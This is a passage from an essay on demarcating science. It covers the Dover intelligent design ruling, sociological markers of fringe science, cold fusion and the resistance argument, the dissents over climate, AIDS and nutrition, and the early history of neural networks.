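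The Talk.Origins Archive transcript of the final session shows Walczak questioning Fuller about creationism. Fuller had testified that morning that intelligent design was not creationism, but in his deposition he had called it "a kind of creationism", and in a 1998 article he had written "intelligent design theory, a.k.a. creationism". Fuller answered that he had been describing the idea's origins, not its scientific content. Walczak also asked him to read a passage from a draft of *Pandas*, which said creation means that forms of life "began abruptly through the agency of an intelligent creator", with fish already having fins and birds having feathers. Fuller agreed that this was one definition of special creation.

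### Judge Jones's ruling

Judge John E. Jones III, a Republican appointed by President George W. Bush, ruled for the parents on 20 December 2005. Applying the tests the law required, he found that a reasonable observer would see the policy as an endorsement of religion, and that its purpose and main effect were to promote religion. Some board members had spoken openly about creationism at meetings, and one had raised money at his church for copies of *Pandas*. Jones concluded that the board's stated aim of improving science education was a sham and that some members had lied under oath to hide their real purpose.

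He also ruled that intelligent design is not science, though he took no position on whether it is true. He gave three reasons and considered any one of them sufficient.

- Its advocates invoke and permit supernatural causes, which scientists have excluded for centuries.
- They argue as creation scientists had done in Arkansas, as if any evidence against evolution were evidence for design.
- Scientists have refuted their criticisms of evolution.

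Jones added that design advocates had not won acceptance among scientists, published peer-reviewed work supporting their theory, or tested it.

Judge Jones used Fuller's testimony against the school board on both science and religion. He cited Fuller's agreement that design advocates wanted to change the rules of science. He also wrote that there was "hardly better evidence" of intelligent design's link with creationism than Fuller's statement that it was a form of creationism. Fuller could fairly complain that Jones passed over his distinction between discovery and justification. But Fuller had accepted that design advocates wanted to allow supernatural causes in science, so Jones did not misrepresent him on that point.

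Wells takes a dispute over what science is as a sign that a revolution has begun, but Judge Jones treated the same dispute as a reason to keep intelligent design out of the classroom. A claimant who tells a court that his theory needs new standards admits that it fails the current ones, and a judge cannot know whether scientists will later adopt the new ones. Lavoisier's success did not help the school board's case, because chemists accepted his theory before anyone required schools to teach it.

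The ruling applied only to the parties in the case, and no higher court reviewed it. Dover's voters had replaced most of the board in November, and the new members did not appeal. They agreed to pay the parents' lawyers about a million dollars.

### Did the judge need to define science?

The policy's religious purpose was enough to make it unconstitutional, so Jones could have ruled without deciding whether intelligent design is science. Jay Wexler, a law professor who opposes teaching intelligent design in public schools, argued in 2006 that Jones should not have decided that question, because doing so was unnecessary and it is dangerous for judges to tell people what science is.

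Richard Katskee, one of the parents' lawyers, replied that it mattered whether intelligent design was science, because the board defended its policy as an improvement to science education. Both sides had also presented weeks of evidence on the question and asked Jones to answer it. Jones wrote that he hoped to spare other courts the same trial, which is probably the best reason for his decision to rule on the question. The Dover board members were careless, and a more disciplined board might leave no record of a religious purpose. A court would then have to look at what students were being taught.

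The judge's reasons are still open to philosophical objections. In a 2006 paper on the decision, Bradley Monton, a philosopher and an atheist, objected that scientists could in principle find evidence of a supernatural cause. If they refused by definition to consider it, he argued, they would no longer be following the evidence. Thomas Nagel, also an atheist, argued two years later that if biologists can have evidence that life arose without a designer, they could also have found evidence for one. It would be simpler to ask what the evidence supports, as Larry Laudan had said of the Arkansas ruling.

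Jones's third reason is open to the same criticism, because a theory that scientists have refuted may still be a scientific theory. A defender of Jones could answer that Behe made two separate claims. Biologists tested and rejected the first, that natural selection could not have produced certain structures. Nobody could test the second, that a designer made them, because Behe did not say what the designer wanted or could do. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on how vague the design claim was, not on whether the designer was supernatural. Jones's argument would have been stronger if he had relied on the absence of tests, which Fuller himself had conceded.

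Most American judges who deal with scientific evidence don't have to define science. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, federal judges have decided whether a jury may hear an expert by asking whether the expert's method is reliable. They may consider whether people can test it and have tested it, whether it has passed peer review, how often it gives wrong results, and whether other experts accept it. No single answer is decisive. Even so, Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on falsifiability.

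### Judging the community

Officials outside the courts rarely get six weeks of expert testimony before judging a scientific claim. In February 2016 physicists announced that they had detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Within days, critics outside the mainstream had posted papers disputing the result on viXra, a rival to arXiv. If the critics were right, about a billion dollars of public money had been wasted. Specialists ignored the papers, mostly because experience had taught them which ones to ignore, but a civil servant doesn't have that experience.

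In *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*, Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) tried to help officials tell fringe science from mainstream science. They published a revised version as *Demarcating Fringe Science for Policy* (2017). This was unexpected from Harry Collins, given his earlier work with Trevor Pinch on parapsychology, and he still thinks a dissenter can usually defend a rejected claim by scientific reasoning. But he and his colleagues want officials to start from the scientific consensus, which requires a way of recognising who belongs to it. They look at how a community works and what its members are trying to do, without judging whether its theories are true or its members rational.

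They start from what Kuhn called the "essential tension". Scientists need enough agreement to build on one another's work and enough independence to find something new. Mainstream scientists feel both demands. Fringe communities differ from them in one or more of the following ways.

- **Pathological individualism.** Members prize individual brilliance and see no need to balance it against the judgement of colleagues.
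- **Primary opposition.** Members organise mainly to attack an accepted theory, such as relativity.
- **Expired claims.** Scientists once debated the claim and then lost interest, perhaps without ever refuting it. Collins and his colleagues call such a claim "past its sell-by date".
- **Revolutionary intent.** Members want to change how science works, for example by giving old books more weight against observation.
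- **Norm violation.** Members break the rules that scientists expect one another to follow, as researchers did when they took tobacco companies' money to create doubt.
- **Oblique orientation.** Practitioners, such as astrologers, address the public and don't try to convince scientists.

These features are family resemblances, and some cases remain unclear. Individualism alone does not make work pathological. The mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture on arXiv and never sent it to a journal. Collins and his colleagues do not count him as pathological, because he put the proof where other mathematicians were sure to check it.

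### The Natural Philosophy Alliance

Their most detailed example is the Natural Philosophy Alliance, an American organisation of dissident physicists founded in 1994. By 2014 it claimed about 130 paying members and more than 800 on its website. Andrew Bartlett, who did most of the fieldwork, interviewed 17 active participants in fringe physics and spoke at three conferences.

The alliance is a clear case of opposition. Of the 2,290 people in an associated database of dissidents in 2014, 249 listed relativity as an interest, more than any other subject. The alliance also fits the description of pathological individualism. One of its leaders, David de Hilster, told the 2012 conference that consensus was "not only wrong, but detrimental and dangerous", and compared scientists who agree to artists who all paint the same picture. The alliance had no journal and published its conference proceedings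 through a self-publishing service.

The other markers fit less well. Physicists stopped debating whether relativity is true decades ago, so the members' claims have arguably expired, but Collins and his colleagues reserve the "expired" marker for groups that are not mainly oppositional. The members address physicists as well as the public, so their orientation is not clearly oblique. Not all of them want to change what counts as evidence. One, an electrical engineer, told Bartlett that he judged new physics by whether he could build something with it or verify it by experiment. Some dissidents blamed a Jewish conspiracy for the success of relativity, which breaks the norm of judging a claim without regard to who makes it. But many others on the fringe follow scientific norms, and some mainstream scientists break them, so Collins and his colleagues think officials will rarely find this marker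 useful.

An official could therefore class the alliance as fringe on two markers without assessing its physics. The members' average age, 65 in the database, would not count against them, but it may help explain why they joined, since retired people have time for unpaid research and no longer have careers to put at risk.

### Could the markers exclude people who are right?

The expired-claims marker is the most likely to exclude a sound minority. By the 1940s most American geologists had stopped taking continental drift seriously, so an official using the markers would probably have put its supporters on the fringe. Twenty years later, geologists accepted that the continents move. Similarly, for long periods physicists did not consider research on the meaning of quantum theory respectable, and journals rejected good work on it, including David Bohm's. The field later proved valuable for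 quantum computing and cryptography. Collins and his colleagues place it in the mainstream, but they were writing after it had become more respectable.

arXiv's filters already use something like this marker. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Brian Josephson accused the site of blacklisting authors. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that it did not target individuals, but he admitted that the system automatically flags papers on topics that have passed their sell-by date.

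Collins and his colleagues could answer that they are describing where the consensus is, and that an official in 1945 who relied on most geologists was acting reasonably. I think this is right about advice, because an official who must decide now should usually follow the specialists, even though they will sometimes be wrong. Deciding which research to fund is different, because a small grant to a dissident costs little and may reveal that the specialists are mistaken. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* adds that sociological criteria are better suited to judging researchers and their work than theories, and cites Lakatos's view that it is not unscientific to work on a failing programme in the hope of reviving it. A fair funder could therefore use the markers to judge how an applicant works, without penalising an unfashionable topic.

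Revolutionary intent raises a different difficulty. Fuller told the Dover court that aiming at a revolution does not disqualify anyone, while Collins and his colleagues think a scientist should be a reluctant revolutionary who preserves as much existing science as possible. Einstein and Max Planck fit their description, but Lavoisier does not seem reluctant. They could reply that he still settled disputes by weighing things, even though he wanted to change chemists' theory and vocabulary. Design advocates, in their view, want to change what counts as evidence to make room for divine intervention. This is a good distinction, but they blur it by also citing an attempt to overturn the second law of thermodynamics as an example of revolutionary intent. Someone could attempt that with ordinary experiments, and an official would need to know some physics to see why it is so radical.

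They also describe intelligent design as an unfalsifiable hypothesis that leads to no new research. Here they are judging the theory rather than the community, so they have not managed to leave the theory out.

### Could a fringe group learn to pass?

An organisation that wants to look mainstream can easily start a journal, recruit people with doctorates, cite mainstream papers and stop praising lone geniuses. If its members also begin to accept criticism and give up claims that fail, they have legitimately become the kind of community that the markers are meant to identify.

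Collins and his colleagues find that university parapsychology, with its careful statistics and peer-reviewed journals, differs from mainstream science on only one marker, the expired claim. A field can therefore work scientifically for decades without establishing that what it studies exists, so an official who wants to know whether telepathy happens still has to look at the experiments.

Imitation without reform is harder to deal with. Collins and his colleagues put a lot of weight on the intentions of a community's members, which are hard to fake for many years but also hard for an outsider to see. The tobacco companies paid for research that looked ordinary, and their aims became clear largely from internal documents. In Dover, Fuller argued that the new design advocates differed from the old creationists because they had scientific training and used the language of biochemistry and information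 theory. The judge reached the opposite conclusion partly because Forrest could show him drafts of *Pandas*, which the parents' lawyers had subpoenaed, and the Discovery Institute's leaked Wedge document, a plan whose aims included replacing materialistic explanations with a belief that God created nature. A school official reading the published book would have seen only the new vocabulary.

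## Does rejection by experts count in a dissident's favour? Climate, AIDS and nutrition

Officials who follow the specialists will sometimes side against a dissident who is right. Many dissidents go further and treat the specialists' hostility as evidence for their own views. This is the resistance argument, whose popular form is the Galileo gambit.

The argument starts from a fair point, since experts did dismiss continental drift and, for years, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), the philosopher Huw Price adds that experts sometimes avoid even looking at an idea because they fear for their reputations. He calls this a "reputation trap", and his main example is cold fusion.

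### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that a tabletop cell had given off more heat than chemistry could explain. They had passed a current through heavy water between palladium and platinum electrodes, and they concluded that nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, were fusing inside the palladium. Fusion normally needs temperatures like those inside the sun. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the extra heat, and within months most physicists considered the claim disreputable as well as false.

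According to Price, anyone who takes cold fusion seriously now risks sharing its disgrace, so few scientists look at new results, and the lack of respectable supporters then seems to confirm that there is nothing to find. He grants that such traps are usually useful, because they keep Kuhn's normal science stable, but he objects to them when wrongly dismissing an idea would mean a great loss. A cheap, clean source of energy would be worth so much, he argues, that cold fusion deserves serious attention if it has even a 5 percent chance of being real.

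Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, argue that the early failed replications were weak evidence against cold fusion. Some of them work in the field and so are hardly neutral, but anyone can check this argument. Fleischmann and Pons had published only a partial description of their method, and they reported extra heat in just 10 to 20 percent of their electrodes. A well-known failed test at MIT used one electrode. At the reported rates, a single test would fail at least 80 percent of the time even if the effect were real. At a 10 percent success rate, ten tests would all fail about a third of the time.

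But this defence, much like that of Kuhn's astrologer, can excuse any number of failures if nobody can say in advance which electrodes should work. A US Department of Energy panel noted in 1989 that believers could discount a good negative experiment as "merely not working for unknown reasons".

Critics also had reasons unrelated to reputation. Ordinary deuterium fusion emits neutrons, and water that stops these neutrons gives off gamma rays of a known energy. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* recounts that Fleischmann and Pons's first manuscript showed a gamma-ray peak at the wrong energy, and that the manuscript changed before publication, after someone pointed this out to Fleischmann at a seminar. On Jerry Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015) made a broader objection to an earlier essay by Price. It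 argued that nobody had ever detected the gamma rays that the process should produce, and that this alone put cold fusion in strong doubt.

Google funded about 30 researchers from 2015 to re-examine cold fusion. In 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no sign of it, though they could not create the conditions its supporters considered most favourable. The European Union then gave two projects a total of almost €10 million, and ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, gave eight others a total of about $10 million. When ARPA-E planned its programme in 2021, it said the field still had no widely accepted experiment that could be reliably repeated.

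Feldman's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (August 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the surroundings of deuterium nuclei affect how they fuse. This is interesting physics, but fusion in a foil doesn't show that a tabletop cell produces useful heat. George Musser's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) is similarly cautious. Musser found a thriving line of research on fusion with exotic atoms, which stretches the boundaries of physics but will not solve the energy crisis. He also mentions that a journal had just rejected a paper Price had co-authored about attitudes to cold fusion, which seems to support Price's point.

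Price has tested his own judgement, which few defenders of unpopular ideas do. He bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years one of two inventors would have fairly convincing evidence of a working device. In 2019 three physicists ruled that he had lost. They were more sympathetic to his much weaker claim that the field deserved attention. That is the claim his argument supports, and it justifies modest research grants.

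Price says that the rejection of cold fusion is weaker evidence against it than we suppose, because many of those who reject the idea haven't examined it. He does not say that rejection makes cold fusion more likely to be real.

### What rejection does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that people make 10,000 unorthodox claims and 1 percent of them are true. Suppose also that experts are very hard on new ideas, rejecting 90 percent of the true claims and 99 percent of the false ones.

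| | Experts reject | Experts accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| False claims | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| All claims | 9,891 | 109 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,891 rejected claims, 90 are true, or about 0.9 percent. A claim has a 1 percent chance of being true before the experts judge it, so rejection lowers that chance slightly. These experts reject nine out of ten true ideas, so a dissident could cite many of their mistakes. Their rejection still counts against an idea, because they reject false ones a little more often. Their acceptance is much stronger evidence, since 10 of the 109 accepted claims are true, or about 9 percent.

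Rejection multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the rate at which experts reject true claims, divided by the rate at which they reject false ones. Here the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the multiplier is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Rejection helps the dissident only if the multiplier is greater than 1, that is, if experts reject true claims more often than false ones.

Even that would not help much if experts reject nearly everything. If they rejected 99 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, a rejected claim would have about a 1.1 percent chance of being true. Rejection would be strong evidence for a claim only if experts accepted most false claims. If they rejected 90 percent of true claims but only 10 percent of false ones, the chance would rise to about 8 percent.

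When the reputation trap makes experts reject true and false claims alike without reading them, the multiplier is close to 1, and the claim keeps about its original 1 percent chance. At most, then, Price's point shows that expert rejection barely lowers a dissident's odds.

A list of vindicated dissidents can't supply the missing premise either, because we remember Marshall and Warren and forget most of the people who were wrong. Price acknowledges that far more fringe proposals have failed than succeeded.

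In some fields, experts have rejected true claims more often than false ones. Soviet biology under Lysenko was one, so biologists' rejection of a geneticist's work there might well have counted in its favour. But we know this because the state dismissed and imprisoned geneticists, and the rejection alone would not have shown it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Subterranean War on Science* reports that opponents of climate science often accuse its researchers of "Lysenkoism". If the accusation were true, the resistance argument would work.

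### Climate science: who was the dissenter?

Opponents of climate science have looked for such corruption. In 2009 someone stole and released climate scientists' private emails, which critics read as proof of misconduct. Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd (2016), in *The ‘Alice in Wonderland’ mechanics of the rejection of (climate) science*, report that nine independent investigations found the allegations groundless. Some critics then called the investigations a whitewash. If critics treat every exoneration as further evidence of a cover-up, nothing could show them that the experts are honest.

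The comparison with Galileo is common in this dispute. Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, said in a 2011 presidential debate that "Galileo got outvoted for a spell". An Australian group that opposes climate policy calls itself the Galileo Movement.

Skeptical Science's *Contrasting climate denial with evidence-based Galileo* replies that the Galileo comparison is backwards, because human-caused warming was once the minority view. In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal would eventually warm the planet. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a steam engineer, told the Royal Meteorological Society that the warming had already begun. Neither persuaded many experts. Most assumed that the climate regulated itself and that people were too weak to alter it.

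Besides this assumption, the experts had good objections, two of which Sherwood (2011) describes in *Science controversies past and present*. Carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the radiation at one of its most important wavelengths, so adding more seemed unlikely to matter, and the oceans looked able to soak up most of what people emitted. In the 1950s, Gilbert Plass used early computers to show that more of the gas would still block more heat, and Roger Revelle and Hans Suess found that the oceans could not take it up quickly. Charles Keeling then found that the amount in the air was rising. Sherwood estimates that the idea took about a century to gain acceptance among the relevant scientists, roughly as long as Copernicus's did. By 2011, more than 95 percent of those who published on the climate accepted it.

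Skeptical Science exaggerates when it says that only the Church stood in Galileo's way. Sherwood mentions scientists who refused to look through Galileo's telescope. Tycho Brahe also had a reasonable objection to Copernicus: the stars should appear to shift if the earth moves around the sun, and he could see no shift. This history is not evidence that the planet is warming. Callendar's isolation in 1938 was no more evidence for his theory than Perry's is for his, and the evidence for Callendar's theory came from later measurements.

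Sherwood thinks it is easy to tell today's contrarians from real revolutionaries, because Copernicus and Einstein each offered one powerful theory, while contrarians offer "a wide range of mutually exclusive and sketchy proposals". Lewandowsky and colleagues collect examples of these contradictions. Some contrarians argue that the climate is not very sensitive to carbon dioxide, and others that present warming is natural because the climate has often changed before. But past changes in sunlight were small, so they could have caused large changes in temperature only if the climate is sensitive. Contrarians also say that the temperature record is unreliable and that it shows warming stopped in 1998. The Galileo gambit, in which contrarians present themselves as lone dissenters from a scientific consensus, contradicts their common claim that no consensus exists.

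Some of these examples show only disagreement among contrarians rather than self-contradiction, but Lewandowsky and colleagues did find one author, Ian Plimer, writing in the same book that carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm and that it has no connection with temperature. Even disagreement among contrarians is a problem for anyone who cites Kuhn, because a group whose members agree only that the experts are wrong has no rival paradigm to offer.

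Some dissenters did better by producing research of their own. Nicholas Lewis and Judith Curry published a low estimate of the climate's sensitivity in 2014, which other specialists could check and weigh against their own estimates. The physicist Richard Muller doubted the temperature record, so he assembled a team to analyse it from scratch, partly with money from a foundation linked to the oil billionaire Charles Koch. The team found that the warming was real. In 2012 Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that he had changed his mind and now thought humans were almost entirely the cause.

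### AIDS: a dissident who won over a government

Peter Duesberg, whom Kuhn declined to call right or wrong, was a distinguished virologist at Berkeley, and experts gave him a hearing. In 1989 he argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, a leading American journal, that HIV accompanies AIDS without causing it, and he quoted Einstein's advice not to stop questioning. He blamed AIDS mainly on recreational drugs and the early AIDS drug AZT, and he thought haemophiliacs fell ill from impurities in the blood products they injected.

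Researchers could test that last idea, because only some haemophiliacs had caught HIV from those products. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues published death rates for all haemophiliacs in Britain. Among patients with severe haemophilia, the yearly death rate stayed at about 8 per 1,000 in those without HIV but rose to about 81 per 1,000 by the early 1990s in those with it. Both groups had used the blood products, so impurities could not explain the difference. In 1996 doctors began to use combinations of drugs that attack HIV, and deaths from AIDS fell sharply wherever patients could get them, but Duesberg did not change his mind.

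By then Duesberg's theory held little interest for specialists, but it interested President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa. In 2000 Mbeki appointed a panel on AIDS that included Duesberg and several others who shared his view, and for years his government held back the drugs that most doctors recommended. In 2008 Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the government could reasonably have treated, judging partly by what neighbouring Botswana and Namibia had managed. They concluded that, because of the delay, more than 330,000 people had died and 35,000 babies had been born with HIV.

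The estimated number of deaths depends on what one thinks South Africa could have achieved. It is also hard to say how many to attribute to Duesberg, since the government objected to the drugs' cost and side effects too. But even a much smaller number would be terrible, and Horgan is right to count Duesberg's influence as part of the cause.

This case complicates Price's argument that investigating cold fusion and finding nothing would cost very little, whereas missing a real effect could mean losing a great deal. Investigating Duesberg's theory was also fairly cheap and worth doing, but acting on it did serious harm. An official who hears that the stakes are too high to ignore a dissident should therefore ask whether the dissident wants a research grant or a change of treatment.

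Horgan complained in 2023 that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had revived the claim that nobody has proved HIV causes AIDS. Kennedy became US health secretary two years later.

### Nutrition: a partly successful dissent

Critics of the advice to eat less fat had more success than Duesberg. In the 1950s the physiologist Ancel Keys argued that saturated fat, which is plentiful in butter and red meat, raises blood cholesterol and so causes heart disease. From 1980 the US government's dietary guidelines advised Americans to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, and in 1990 they limited total fat to 30 percent of calories. The British physiologist John Yudkin blamed sugar instead, and the American doctor Robert Atkins recommended a diet very low in carbohydrates. Many nutritionists treated both men as cranks. The journalist Gary Taubes revived the case in 2002 with an article in the *New York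 Times Magazine* headlined "What if It's All Been a Big Fat Lie?"

The critics combined several claims, and these have fared differently.

They were largely right about total fat. The Women's Health Initiative, a trial of almost 49,000 American women, assigned some of them to a low-fat diet. After about eight years, those women had heart disease and strokes at nearly the same rate as the others. In a Spanish trial, people who ate a Mediterranean diet with plenty of olive oil or nuts had about 30 percent fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths than people advised to cut down on fat. The researchers corrected and republished that trial in 2018 because of mistakes in assigning people to groups, but the result was similar. In 2015 the expert committee that advises on the US guidelines stopped recommending a limit on total fat.

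Critics of official dietary advice have a weaker case on saturated fat. In 2020 Lee Hooper and colleagues pooled the long-term trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. People who cut down on saturated fat for at least two years had about 17 percent fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, although the trials showed little or no effect on the number of deaths. This is a benefit, though critics can fairly say it is smaller than decades of official warnings implied.

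Taubes's own explanation of obesity, that carbohydrates are especially fattening because they raise insulin, has done worst. To his credit, he co-founded an organisation that paid for trials, including some run by scientists who doubted him. Kevin Hall, a government researcher, kept 17 overweight men in a hospital ward and switched them to a diet with the same calories but hardly any carbohydrate. They did not lose body fat any faster. In a larger trial at Stanford, which the organisation also helped to fund, Christopher Gardner and colleagues assigned 609 adults to a healthy low-fat or a healthy low-carbohydrate diet. After a year the low-fat group had lost 5.3 kilograms on average and the low-carbohydrate group 6.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Taubes blamed the design of Hall's study and kept his theory.

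US policy has since moved further towards the critics than the evidence has. The guidelines that Kennedy's department and the Department of Agriculture issued in January 2026 recommend more protein and full-fat dairy, and list butter and beef tallow among the options for cooking. The government set aside many of its expert advisory committee's recommendations, but the guidelines kept the old advice to get no more than 10 percent of calories from saturated fat. For someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, that is about 22 grams, and three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter use up nearly all of it. This makes it hard to follow all the new advice at once. The policy change is also poor evidence that the critics were right about saturated fat, just as Mbeki's support was poor evidence for Duesberg.

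### Why some dissenters got further

New results explain most of the difference between these cases. Callendar's successors answered the objections to his theory one at a time, and large trials supported the critics of low-fat diets on one of their claims. In both cases, researchers with no stake in the dissenters' success reached the same results. Duesberg's supporters had no comparable results, and the haemophilia figures contradicted their claims.

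Engaging with critics also helped, mainly because it let other people sort the sound claims from the unsound ones. Taubes paid sceptics to test his theory, so we now know more about where it fails. Willingness to change one's mind seems to matter less to the fate of an idea than one might expect. Muller changed his mind and Taubes mostly did not, but nutritionists still accepted Taubes's point about total fat because they could check it without him. A dissident's stubbornness does more harm when only people who already believe the claim can check it.

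We have only a few cases and already know their outcomes, so it would be easy to pick out whatever the successful dissenters had in common. The simplest explanation for the different outcomes is that the critics of low-fat diets were partly right and Duesberg was wrong. Good conduct can't make a false idea true, but it lets outsiders find out sooner whether an idea is true, and cold fusion researchers could take advantage of that. Ventura (2026), in *Cold Fusion & The Hype Cycle*, uses Kuhn's model to explain how scientists treated them, but leaves open whether cold fusion works. A cell that produced extra heat on demand in a sceptic's laboratory would help their case far more than any account of how badly physicists behaved in 1989.

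## Can a revolution be recognised while it happens? Neural networks from perceptrons to deep learning

Supporters of neural networks spent decades in much the same position as the cold fusion researchers, believing that most experts had written off their approach too soon. But in 2012 the supporters produced a demonstration that won over many of their rivals, and neural networks now dominate artificial intelligence. Because we know the outcome, we can ask whether anyone could have recognised the revolution earlier.

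AI researchers have pursued two main approaches since the 1950s. In symbolic AI, people write programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules, such as "if the patient has a fever, look for an infection". A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and joined by connections of different strengths. Researchers show the network examples instead of writing rules, and use a procedure that adjusts the strengths when the network gets an example wrong. People who think the mind works in this way are called connectionists.

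### Rosenblatt's perceptron and Minsky and Papert's reply

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed an early neural network called the perceptron. In July 1958 he demonstrated it to the press in Washington with the US Office of Naval Research, which funded his work. The perceptron, simulated on a computer, correctly identified whether a square was on the left or right of a field in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt said that later perceptrons would recognise people and, after only one more step, though a difficult one, translate speech instantly.

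Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, points out that the perceptron had not learned what a square was. It judged how similar two pictures were by how much they overlapped, so it could not have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size scattered over the field. Neural networks now recognise faces and translate speech, but these abilities took about half a century to develop, and in 1958 nobody had good reason to expect them from a machine that could tell left from right.

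Researchers in symbolic AI were unimpressed. In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left neural networks out of *Computers and Thought*, an important early collection of AI research, because they found the approach's progress "barely discernible". The omission looks like what Gieryn calls monopolisation, but they also had a reason for it, since symbolic programs could already prove theorems in logic.

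Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent several years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working out what perceptrons could not do. They published the results as *Perceptrons* in 1969. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the project, and that they had wanted to stop money going to work they considered misguided.

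Their proofs concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. The simplest illustration is a unit that should output yes when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit multiplies each input (1 for on, 0 for off) by a weight, *a* or *b*, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It must therefore meet four conditions.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0, so 0 must not be greater than *t*.
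- With only the first input on, *a* must be greater than *t*.
- With only the second on, *b* must be greater than *t*.
- With both on, *a* + *b* must not be greater than *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*. By the first condition, *t* is at least 0, so 2*t* is at least *t*, and *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. This breaks the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

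An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Rosenblatt and his colleagues knew that extra layers would help, but they had no good method of training them. Minsky and Papert proved no such general results about these larger networks and offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending their work to such networks would be "sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was certainly a bad guess, but they presented it as a guess.

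### Who wrote the history

For years, people in AI said that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be a dead end. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this the official history and argues that it grew out of the success of symbolic AI, whose researchers needed to justify their position. The military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided about 75 percent of American AI funding in the decade from 1964 and gave most of it to a few centres of symbolic research. Neural network projects were already in trouble by the mid-1960s, before Minsky and Papert's book came out. Readers then took the book's proofs about one kind of network as evidence against all of them.

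When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history, casting Minsky and Papert as the men who had stopped a promising field. Minsky opened a 1988 conference talk by saying, "Everybody seems to think I'm the devil." In *One AI or Many?* (The Daily Papert), an essay from the same period, Papert complained that the standard version gave him a part in a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial. Kuhn had said that the winners of a revolution rewrite the textbooks, and in this case they did it twice. According to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), AI insiders have written most histories of the field, so the problem goes beyond perceptrons.

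In 1969 nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers. That was a sensible reason to work on something else, whoever controlled the money, though a poor reason to declare the approach dead. Olazaran therefore goes too far when he argues, like Harry Collins, that technical superiority cannot explain who won a controversy because the controversy itself decides which side is superior.

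### The connectionists of 1986

David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues published two volumes called *Parallel Distributed Processing* in 1986. The work included back-propagation, a way of training extra layers that others had found earlier without attracting much notice. When the network makes a mistake, the method works backwards from the last layer to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, then changes each connection slightly to reduce the error. The group also built a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs from examples, and for a while it added "-ed" to irregular verbs, as children do.

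The connectionists could now answer the objection of 1969, and they had some small but striking demonstrations. Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. In 1987 the psychologist Walter Schneider published "Connectionism: Is It a Paradigm Shift for Psychology?", which compared the movement with Kuhn's account and expressed both enthusiasm and caution. In 1988 the programming column *Programming Paradigms* introduced a connectionist algorithm as an example of a clash of paradigms.

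Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks could not explain thinking, though they might explain how the brain carries out symbolic processes. They reasoned that anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary, because thoughts have parts that we can rearrange, whereas a network might learn one without the other. The vision researcher Tomaso Poggio joked that a virus infects brain scientists every twenty years, and that it had brought Gestalt psychology in the 1920s, cybernetics in the 1940s, perceptrons in the 1960s and now connectionism.

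According to the thesis *Connectionism, disciplinary identity and continuity*, Kuhn's model tacitly shaped the claims of both connectionism's supporters and its critics. Critics in psychology and biology were inconsistent about whether connectionism continued their own discipline's work, while critics in AI, a field with a less secure status, insisted that it continued theirs. Whether critics called connectionism a break therefore depended partly on the status of their own field.

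After a study recommended spending $390 million on neural networks over eight years, DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months. Its deputy director of research said that small networks performed modestly on small problems, and that people believed large networks would perform well on large ones. He called the programme a gamble because the theory was "not good enough to support that statement".

### The image contest of 2012

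This belief turned out to be right, but nobody could test it properly in 1988 because computers were too slow and there were too few examples to learn from. During the 1990s and 2000s, most machine-learning researchers preferred other methods that were easier to train and analyse, but Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and a few others kept working on neural networks.

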